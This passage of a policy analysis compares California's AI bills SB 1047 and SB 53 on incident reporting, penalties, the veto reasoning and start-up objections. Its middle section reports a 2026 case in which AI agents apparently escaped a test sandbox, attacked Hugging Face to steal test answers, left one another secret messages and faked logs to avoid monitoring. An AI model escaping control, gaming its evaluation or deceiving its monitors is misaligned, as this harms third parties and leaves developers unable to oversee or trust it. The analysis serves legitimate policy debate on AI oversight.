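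Only the deception item applies before anyone has been harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. A report made after someone is hurt could come too late to prevent the harm. A difficult case for the list came in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In November of that year, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still had to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

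From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. It may let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's.

### Whistleblowers

A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a danger or violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That danger can come from one of the developer's smaller models. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

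If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. If the company loses, a court can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is strong, but few people qualify. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes an engineer in another department who stumbles on a problem and an outside contractor hired to attack the company's models and find weaknesses. SB 1047 would have protected both. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is a bit strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other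 employees who report violations of SB 53. But those employees lack SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

### Penalties and yearly review

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones also have to publish and report but face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they don't.

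SB 53 imposes no penalty for causing a catastrophe as such. A developer that published an honest framework, followed it and reported on time would owe nothing under SB 53 however many people died, though victims could still sue under ordinary law. The San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it described the $1 million as the maximum penalty for causing a mass-casualty event, or $20,000 per life.

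The earlier example of a laboratory that spent $150 million on computing also shows how the penalties differ, if we assume its revenue is $600 million. If it never publishes a framework and nothing goes wrong, SB 1047 would have imposed no civil penalty, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. If it neglects its security and thieves steal the weights, SB 1047 would have allowed a $15 million penalty plus damages. SB 53 allows a penalty for the neglect only if the laboratory broke its own framework, and caps it at $1 million per violation.

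SB 53 enacts about half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It includes the limited checks before any harm occurs, but it doesn't make a developer share liability if its weak safety protocol contributes to a catastrophe. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care," but this finding creates no duty.

By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider new evidence, thresholds in federal and international rules, and whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so each change will take a new bill.

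SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that govern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Like SB 1047, it requires a plan for CalCompute only if the legislature provides the money.

### Newsom's signing message

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, presented the law as the result of the process he started after the veto. He called the Working Group's report a "roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and wrote that SB 53 built on it. He said the law would help the state monitor and respond to critical safety incidents and give others a model while the country had no comprehensive federal framework. If the federal government adopted standards at least as protective, he wanted the legislature to align California's rules with them so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements.

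He wrote that the law would allow the state "to act quickly" to protect the public. SB 53 gives officials information they might act on, but it does not authorize any agency to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

In his message, Newsom did not mention the audits or explain how SB 53 answered his objections that SB 1047 focused on the size of models and neglected how people use them. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, and its main duties do not depend on whether a model is used in a hospital or a video game. Newsom left out two possible arguments: that an imperfect threshold matters less when the duties it triggers are light, and that the yearly review makes the law more adaptable.

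### The two bills side by side

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed with the version of SB 53 that he signed.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
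| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and no release while an unreasonable risk remained | None, but large developers must follow the frameworks they write |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to stop training and every copy under its control | No requirement |
| Audits | Yearly outside audits from 2026, with published reports | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk of harm | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, mostly for events that have already caused harm; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
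| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, only after harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, without any need for harm, for large developers only |
| State body | New Board of Frontier Models to approve thresholds, audit rules and guidance | No new regulator; existing agencies collect reports and advise the legislature |

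## The objection that the evidence was thin and the target wrong

### What Newsom wrote

Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He thought that the bill had the wrong target, because it selected models by their cost and computation, and that it rested on too little evidence about where AI was heading.

Newsom's objections to the bill's target implied that SB 1047 was both too narrow and too broad. He warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, so a law about large models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A rule can have both faults, but the remedies differ. Covering dangerous small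 models means regulating more developers, many of them small companies, while sparing basic functions means regulating less.

On evidence, Newsom refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He didn't define the phrase, but he presumably meant a study of how fast AI systems are gaining abilities and what dangers are likely to follow. He pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing and his own agencies' studies of threats to California's infrastructure as examples of the right approach.

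Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve," and he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He accepted that California might have to legislate alone if Congress did nothing. He also called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors," which sounds more like SB 1047 than the law he later signed.

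Newsom did not mention China, open models or start-ups in his veto message, although opponents had argued about all three. The closest he came was to express a general worry about curtailing innovation and to note that most of the leading AI companies are in California. He may have left out the reason that moved him, so the omissions don't rule those explanations out, but any evidence for them has to come from outside the message.

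### Size or use

The best argument for regulating uses is that a model's danger depends on how it is used. The same model may suggest recipes and recommend drug doses in a hospital, but only a mistake about doses is likely to kill someone. The hospital knows how far its staff rely on the answers, which the developer usually doesn't. Medicine, aviation and banking already have regulators who understand those settings. A rule about uses would also cover small models, and it wouldn't go out of date when developers learned to get the same ability from less computation.

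Computation is a crude measure. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 operations, and it expected the other major laboratories to pass that threshold soon. If those estimates were right, the threshold separated leading companies whose models were close competitors.

The reply is that the dangers SB 1047 addressed don't depend on a particular use. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't disclose that purpose, and thieves who steal a model's weights can use them however they like. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it, before anyone uses it. In all these cases, the developer is best placed to take precautions. It can't measure the abilities of a model it hasn't trained yet, but it can estimate how much computation the training will take,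 so lawmakers use computation as a first filter. Wiener's figure of 10^26 matches the earlier threshold in the 2023 federal executive order on AI and is ten times the European Union's, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). The European law has separate rules for high-risk uses and for powerful general models, so a legislature can regulate both.

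SB 1047 combined the two approaches that Newsom presented as alternatives, a threshold of cost and computation and an evaluation of a system's actual risks. A model's size determined whether its developer had to test for critical harm, and the test results largely determined which safeguards the developer needed. A developer whose enormous model turned out to be harmless would still have had to pay for security, audits and paperwork, even though it had little danger to guard against. Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" is also a slightly odd description of the bill, because the bill put its duties on the model's developer. A company that used someone else's large model to summarize its email would have had no new duties.

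The complaint about small models is stronger, because SB 1047 would not have covered them. But that is a reason to pass a law on small models in addition to SB 1047. By his own count, Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the 30 days before the veto, and none of them would have conflicted with a law about large models.

### The threshold in SB 53

SB 53, which Newsom signed the year after the veto, has the same target as SB 1047, which suggests that the reliance on size did not decide the veto. A small, specialized model trained with 10^24 operations to design toxins would have been outside SB 1047, and its developer has no duties under SB 53 unless it also trains a much larger model. Even then, the duties to publish and report concern the larger models. SB 53 also does no more than SB 1047 to address hospitals, critical decisions or sensitive data. The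 law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* contrasts SB 53, which focuses on how models are developed, with risk-based laws about how people later use them.

In some respects, SB 53 answers Newsom's objection less well than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have fully covered a laboratory with a very dangerous, expensive model and few customers, but SB 53 exempts such a laboratory from most duties if its revenue is below a set threshold. Newsom had also called adaptability critical. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its training-compute thresholds every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change those in SB 53.

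The drafting history is even more telling. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) lists the ways Wiener narrowed SB 53 before its final votes, including "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold." A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. The earlier text had therefore covered some models below the threshold, and Wiener removed them in the same round of amendments that he worked on with Newsom's administration. Nobody has said publicly who asked for this change. But Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 because it overlooked small models, had an opportunity to keep some of them in SB 53 and signed the version without them.

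Newsom's defenders could say that an imperfect threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light. That is a fair answer to his objection about regulating harmless large models, because SB 53 mostly requires their developers to publish documents, a much lighter burden than a duty of care backed by damages. It doesn't answer his objection about missing dangerous small models. They are just as dangerous when the rules for large ones are light, and a weak law may give the public as much false reassurance as a strong one. Newsom himself admitted that the bill "does a little, not enough," according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

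So Newsom's stated objection to regulating by size cannot explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The bills do differ in how much they demanded of companies above the threshold.

### Whether the Working Group supplied the evidence

The demand for evidence fits the two decisions better. Newsom asked for a study and convened experts, Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, and Newsom signed it. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that one of the report's principles was that policy should rest on empirical research. On this view, Newsom meant what he wrote in 2024 and followed through on it in 2025.

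A better version of this argument doesn't depend on the report having settled anything. A government needs less evidence to require disclosure than to require precautions. A court needs some idea of which precautions work before it can hold a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care, and Anthropic had argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew. The state needs only a reason to want the information before it makes a developer publish its precautions. A governor who thought the evidence was thin could therefore consistently veto a law requiring precautions and sign one requiring disclosure, hoping that disclosure would produce evidence for stronger rules later.

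But a governor who mainly wanted to spare companies expense would also have vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The provisions that Wiener removed from SB 53 are a better test of the governor's motive, because some of them would have given the state more evidence at some expense to companies. Wiener dropped the audits and shortened the list of reportable incidents, although the Working Group had favored audits and a broad definition of incidents. A governor whose first concern was evidence should have resisted both changes.

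Newsom's concern may have been sincere despite these cuts. His staff may have accepted some of them to get a bill that could pass, or may have had nothing to do with them. Even so, the report seems to have done more to make a frontier law politically acceptable than to determine its contents. It hardly mattered whether the report contained an "empirical trajectory analysis" in any strict sense, since Newsom never said what would count as one.

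### The claim that the risks were hypothetical

Many of SB 1047's critics went further than Newsom and said there was no real danger to regulate. Some technology executives dismissed the bill's premise as "science fiction," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Members of Congress from California called its concerns "hypothetical" in a letter.

This objection was reasonable, if incomplete, in 2024. No AI system had killed large numbers of people or caused $500 million in damage to infrastructure. Aviation regulators can study crashes, but the case for SB 1047 rested on laboratory tests, expert judgment and extrapolation. Rules based on a wrong guess might have required the wrong precautions and been hard to undo.

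Wiener's side answered that it is unwise to wait for a record of accidents when the first one might be a catastrophe. The companies' own warnings supported this answer. In its 2026 complaint against OpenAI, California points out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Four advocacy groups rely heavily on similar warnings in a separate suit against five AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

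A real case relevant to this argument occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. Hundreds of AI agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. No one was physically hurt.

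Wiener told Mission Local that events had vindicated his side against its critics. He was right about the mechanism, since AI agents escaped their developer's control and attacked a third party on their own initiative, which people had been calling science fiction. The mass casualties and enormous losses that SB 1047 was meant to prevent still haven't happened. The incident makes such a catastrophe more plausible, but it doesn't show how likely one is.

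The incident also bears on the dispute over size and use. The agents were being tested, and at least one of the models behind them was unreleased, so a rule about high-risk uses would not have applied. The models came from one of the largest developers, as did those in the incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed. This favors a rule aimed at large developers, though perhaps less than it seems. The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that a company that has disclosed no such incident may still have had one.

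None of this could have influenced Newsom, who had signed SB 53 ten months earlier. In his SB 1047 veto message, he had already rejected the claim that the risks were hypothetical, so if he was sincere, he did not need persuading that the danger was real. That claim may have swayed other people.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the incident

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

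Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI were less sure. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with each part of the definition of a critical safety incident. Only the item on deceiving the developer could apply, because the others require injury, death or catastrophic damage. It has three conditions:

- **Deception.** The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
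- **No test designed to provoke it.** The deception must have happened outside an evaluation meant to elicit that behavior. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this condition too, since OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, and an attack on a real company was no part of the plan.
- **Higher catastrophic risk.** The incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because an intrusion with limited financial damage is a long way from mass death or a billion dollars of losses.

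KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The lawyers' reading is closer to the text, which excludes only a test designed to produce the deceptive behavior itself.

The argument that the agents had been deceptive became stronger after the hearing. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving the developer to escape monitoring.

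On the remaining question, catastrophic risk, the case for a report is also better than Snow's short answer suggests. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an escape from the developer's control among the ways a model can cause a catastrophe. Both happened on a small scale. A company could still argue in good faith that a small attack doesn't demonstrate a material increase in the risk of a huge one, and a court might agree.

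Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that SB 53 requires a report only if an incident both involved deception and revealed a greater danger, though officials often need a report to find that out. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena recommend basic reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and want an agency to have the power to refine the rules. New York and Illinois have copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws have the same gap.

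Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and the attack provided some of the best yet about how advanced agents behave, but by the state's own interpretation SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to hand it over. Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos replied to critics that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But its yearly review covers the definitions of frontier models and their developers and doesn't mention the list of incidents, though the legislature can amend that list at any time. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has asked for SB 53 to be made stronger.

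Compliance with the rest of the law is uncertain too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### The attorney general's suit

The state did act, but through Attorney General Rob Bonta, whom Californians elect separately from the governor. He announced an investigation in September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

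The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state sue to end a public nuisance, roughly a condition that endangers or obstructs a whole community. According to a summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without matching safeguards, and deceptively by making misleading statements about safety. He also counts the agents' use of stolen credentials as deception by the company.

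Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That is a small sum unless a court counts a great many violations. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

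Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He bases this on what OpenAI knew in 2026 about its models and its flawed test environment, so even if he wins, it won't follow that legislators should have foreseen the attack in 2024.

The suit gives some support to people who thought California could manage without SB 1047, since Attorney General Bonta found other laws to sue under. It also shows the limits of relying on those laws. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. He alleges that the company has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. A reporting law is supposed to get such information to the state before the state has to sue for it.

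SB 53 may still matter to the case against OpenAI. Bonta alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about safety. If those policies were part of its published safety framework, breaking them would violate SB 53. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk could also violate it. Neither violation depends on whether the attack was reportable.

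### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the attack

"I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," Wiener told Mission Local, explaining that the bill could apply in several ways. Wiener has an interest in saying so because Newsom vetoed his bill, but the enrolled text mostly supports the claim.

The models would first have had to qualify as covered models. OpenAI hasn't published the compute or cost figures, but training its most advanced models of 2026 very probably took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

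Wiener's case is strongest on the duty to report. The safety incidents listed in SB 1047 included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The attack on Hugging Face fits both descriptions. The bill didn't require deception or physical injury, and it made no exception for tests. But the event had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which resembles the condition that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy in SB 53. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it. That seems a strained reading of a clause meant to give the state early warning, and a company facing a 72-hour deadline would have been wise to report.

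A report to the attorney general would have changed less in this case than one might expect, because OpenAI publicly disclosed what its agents had done within days of learning of it. The duty to report might have mattered more for any of the other losses of control that also raised the risk of critical harm.

It is much harder to show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill would have required a developer to assess a model and put safeguards in place before releasing it or using it for anything besides training and evaluation. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, so those duties may not have applied yet to the unreleased model. The duties that began before training would have applied, including having a safety protocol and the ability to carry out a full shutdown. But OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, so it would not have known to order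 a shutdown before then.

SB 1047 would have given Bonta a stronger case afterwards if OpenAI had broken one of those duties. He could have sought a civil penalty only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, but property damage and theft both counted as harm, and the agents used stolen credentials to break into a company's servers. The maximum penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $150 million to train would have been $15 million, equal to 6,000 penalties of $2,500 each.

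Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of Encode, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. The audits would have begun in 2026, but the first audit of OpenAI might not have been finished by July. An auditor probably wouldn't have found the software flaw that let the agents out, because OpenAI didn't know about it. Weak monitoring would have been easier to find. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. An auditor who compared the company's monitoring with its written protocol might have noticed that the monitoring wasn't working.

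Audits would probably have made the most difference after the attack. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and it set the terms. Mission Local reported that their investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to assess whether OpenAI was complying with its legal duties, and OpenAI would have had to publish the report with limited redactions. The audits that Wiener dropped from SB 53 wouldn't have begun until 2030, too late for this incident.

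## The objection that the rules would burden start-ups and drive out innovation

Newsom wrote only a few words about innovation in his veto message, but SB 1047's business opponents complained mainly that the bill would harm it. They argued that the bill would frighten investors, protect the biggest companies from new competitors and push AI firms out of California.

### The case in 2024

Y Combinator opposed SB 1047 in a June 2024 letter signed by more than 140 founders. About half of the start-ups it supported worked on AI. The founders wrote that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent," according to Gardiner and Korte (2024), in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*. They objected to being liable for other people's misuse of their models, and to wording they thought a court might stretch to cover ordinary software.

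The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It argued that a start-up couldn't be sure the bill wouldn't apply to it. A covered start-up would have to hire expensive outside lawyers, while a large company already employs many, and pay for audits even though there was no agreed way to measure AI safety. The firm expected lawyers to advise their clients to list every conceivable danger in their statements to the state, which would make the statements less useful. The firm said founders would avoid these burdens by starting their companies elsewhere.

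The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) added that "even a slight migration" of start-ups could hurt California, which had a budget deficit and depended heavily on capital gains taxes. On 6 August the association was still attacking an old draft. It quoted a rule that an Assembly committee had already removed, which required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability.

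Some start-ups that develop or use AI supported the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

### Newsom's "chilling effect"

On 17 September, while SB 1047 awaited his decision, Newsom discussed it at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He said his administration had spent a couple of years looking for "rational regulation that supports risk taking, but not recklessness." He said the bill made this difficult because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (TechCrunch, *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047*, 2024).

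When Newsom warned of a "chilling effect," he named the people who build and share open models and didn't mention start-ups' legal bills in general. He also hinted that opponents were exaggerating how much the bill would disrupt the industry overnight. He was more worried about the cumulative effect of "signing wrong bills over the course of a few years," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said.

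The opponents had been using the same phrase for months. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Andreessen Horowitz had warned in an open letter of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto repeated the warning almost word for word. Lawyers use the phrase often enough that he could have picked it up anywhere, and he was speaking to a room of technology people who probably liked hearing it. Still, twelve days before the veto, he was publicly expressing one of the opponents' main worries.

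### What a start-up would have paid

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million cost threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spent more than that on training. Its evidence was that several start-ups had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay its staff and will probably train several models.

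The firm's own figures suggest that start-ups were far below the threshold. It named three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. None of these came from a small company, and 3 × 10^25 is less than a third of the bill's main compute threshold. The firm took that number from the bill's fine-tuning rule, which applied only to people modifying a model that was already covered. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but a start-up making cheap modifications would not have counted as a developer.

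Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that the computation used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and argued that the bill would therefore soon cover many start-ups. This would have been a good objection to Wiener's February draft, but he had since resolved the problem by adding a minimum training cost.

The bill would have imposed real costs on a start-up with enough money to train a frontier model. If lawyers, auditors and extra tests had cost it $5 million a year, that would have been 5 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run the bill covered, which is unwelcome but probably not ruinous. The possible damages after a catastrophe are harder to estimate, because the bill didn't cap them.

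This also weakens the argument that SB 1047 favored big companies. The trade association Chamber of Progress said in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the largest firms would gain an unfair advantage. Fixed compliance costs usually hurt small companies more, but SB 1047 exempted small companies while covering the largest ones. The costs would have put a newcomer at a disadvantage only once it grew large enough to be covered. OpenAI and trade groups representing Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, which is some evidence that these companies did not expect it to protect them.

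### The missing cost estimates

Neither Andreessen Horowitz nor the venture capital association estimated in its letter what compliance would cost a company. The consulting firm Encina Advisors came closest to a forecast in *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce published on one of its websites. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state.

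The analysis behind this objection is thin. Encina described the size of the industry and argued that the bill would create uncertainty, but didn't estimate what compliance would cost or how many companies would move. Its evidence about start-ups came from *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with Anjney Midha that Andreessen Horowitz published to explain its own objections. Midha asked, for instance, whether the bill's $100 million threshold included salaries and data, a question the enrolled bill settled.

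Encina admitted that the potential loss was difficult to quantify. Its figures for what was at stake, including 111,259 jobs and $24 billion in wages, were for a category that includes most research in engineering and the physical and life sciences. It also described a rise in capital gains taxes from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is 132 percent.

The legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimated only the state's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning CalCompute, the public computing cluster, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee was examining the July text, which still included audits, but it didn't estimate what they would cost companies.

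### Fewer models to build on

Most AI start-ups build products on models that someone else has trained. The venture capital association counted more than 4,200 AI start-ups in California that had raised money since 2020, and SB 1047 would have imposed duties on almost none of them. They could still have suffered if large developers had released fewer models or released them later. Andreessen Horowitz warned that start-ups "may suddenly lose access" to a model if the attorney general had it shut down. This argument is stronger than the one about compliance costs, because a threshold that exempts start-ups would not protect them from these effects.

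Safety testing alone would probably not have delayed releases much. The large laboratories had already promised the White House that they would test their models, as Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* ("a16z" is Andreessen Horowitz). The threat of damages might have delayed releases more, since a company that can be sued over weak safeguards has a reason to wait. But the bill was meant to hold back dangerous models, so delay is a drawback only when a developer holds back a safe one. The bill's critics did not estimate how often that would happen.

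In his letter, Wiener assured the investors that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, but the draft at the time still allowed penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. That did not change until the August amendments, so investors who worried about liability in July had a more accurate view of the bill on this point than Wiener gave them.

Andreessen Horowitz's best evidence was that Apple and Meta had recently announced they would hold back some AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Large companies do sometimes withhold products from a big market. But Apple objected to competition rules for large technology platforms, so the example is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a duty to prevent catastrophes.

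### Leaving California

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state," according to Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley*. The two sides disagreed on the legal question of whether a company could have escaped the law by leaving.

Wiener said that developers couldn't escape the bill by moving, because it would apply to any developer doing business in California, as the state's privacy law does. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill's text didn't mention doing business in California. Courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, so the firm concluded that a developer could avoid the bill by moving. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide who was right. Even if the firm was right, the bill would have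 given an incentive to move only to the few companies large enough to be covered.

The evidence that AI companies would have left is weak. Andreessen Horowitz noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that Tesla and HP had moved their headquarters to Texas or were building elsewhere. All of this predated SB 1047. The venture capital association reported that more than 850 Californian AI start-ups had already raised $31 billion in 2024. Wiener had introduced the bill in February, so much of that money probably arrived while it was pending. Investors may have expected the bill to fail, but they did not act as if California was about to become a bad place for AI.

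AI companies had good reason to stay in California. According to Encina, start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area received 52.6 percent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2023. Encina stressed that this concentration gave the state a lot to lose, but it also meant that a company that left would be moving away from its investors and the people it wanted to hire. Wiener made the point more bluntly, writing that for the most advanced technology "Miami and Austin are not a thing."

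### SB 53 and the revenue line

Several business groups still opposed SB 53 when it reached its last committee hearing on 11 September 2025. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

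Those amendments had made it hard to argue that SB 53 would burden start-ups. A company below the new $500 million revenue threshold has only light duties, even if it trains a frontier model. It can publish the required facts in the technical description that developers often already release with a model.

Andreessen Horowitz still objected on behalf of start-ups, but its argument had changed. In GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the "biggest danger" was the precedent, because start-ups could not afford to deal with "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes." If the other 49 states copied SB 53 exactly, almost every start-up would be exempt from the main duties in all of them. McCune's argument works only if other states write stricter laws, so it supports a federal rule more than it counts against SB 53.

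Among the larger companies, Anthropic supported SB 53. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step," according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a poor test of the 2024 predictions about SB 1047. It requires no audits and creates no duty of care or new liability for harm, so SB 1047 might have driven companies away even if SB 53 never does. Low compliance costs would not prove much while it is unclear whether companies are complying. Predictions about relocation have not become more certain since 2024. The *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026), which the state received in January 2026, covered a separate proposal for a commission to oversee frontier AI companies. It estimated the state's own costs at tens of millions of dollars a year. It said companies might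 change their research or investment in response, but that whether this would happen "is uncertain."

### What the objection changed

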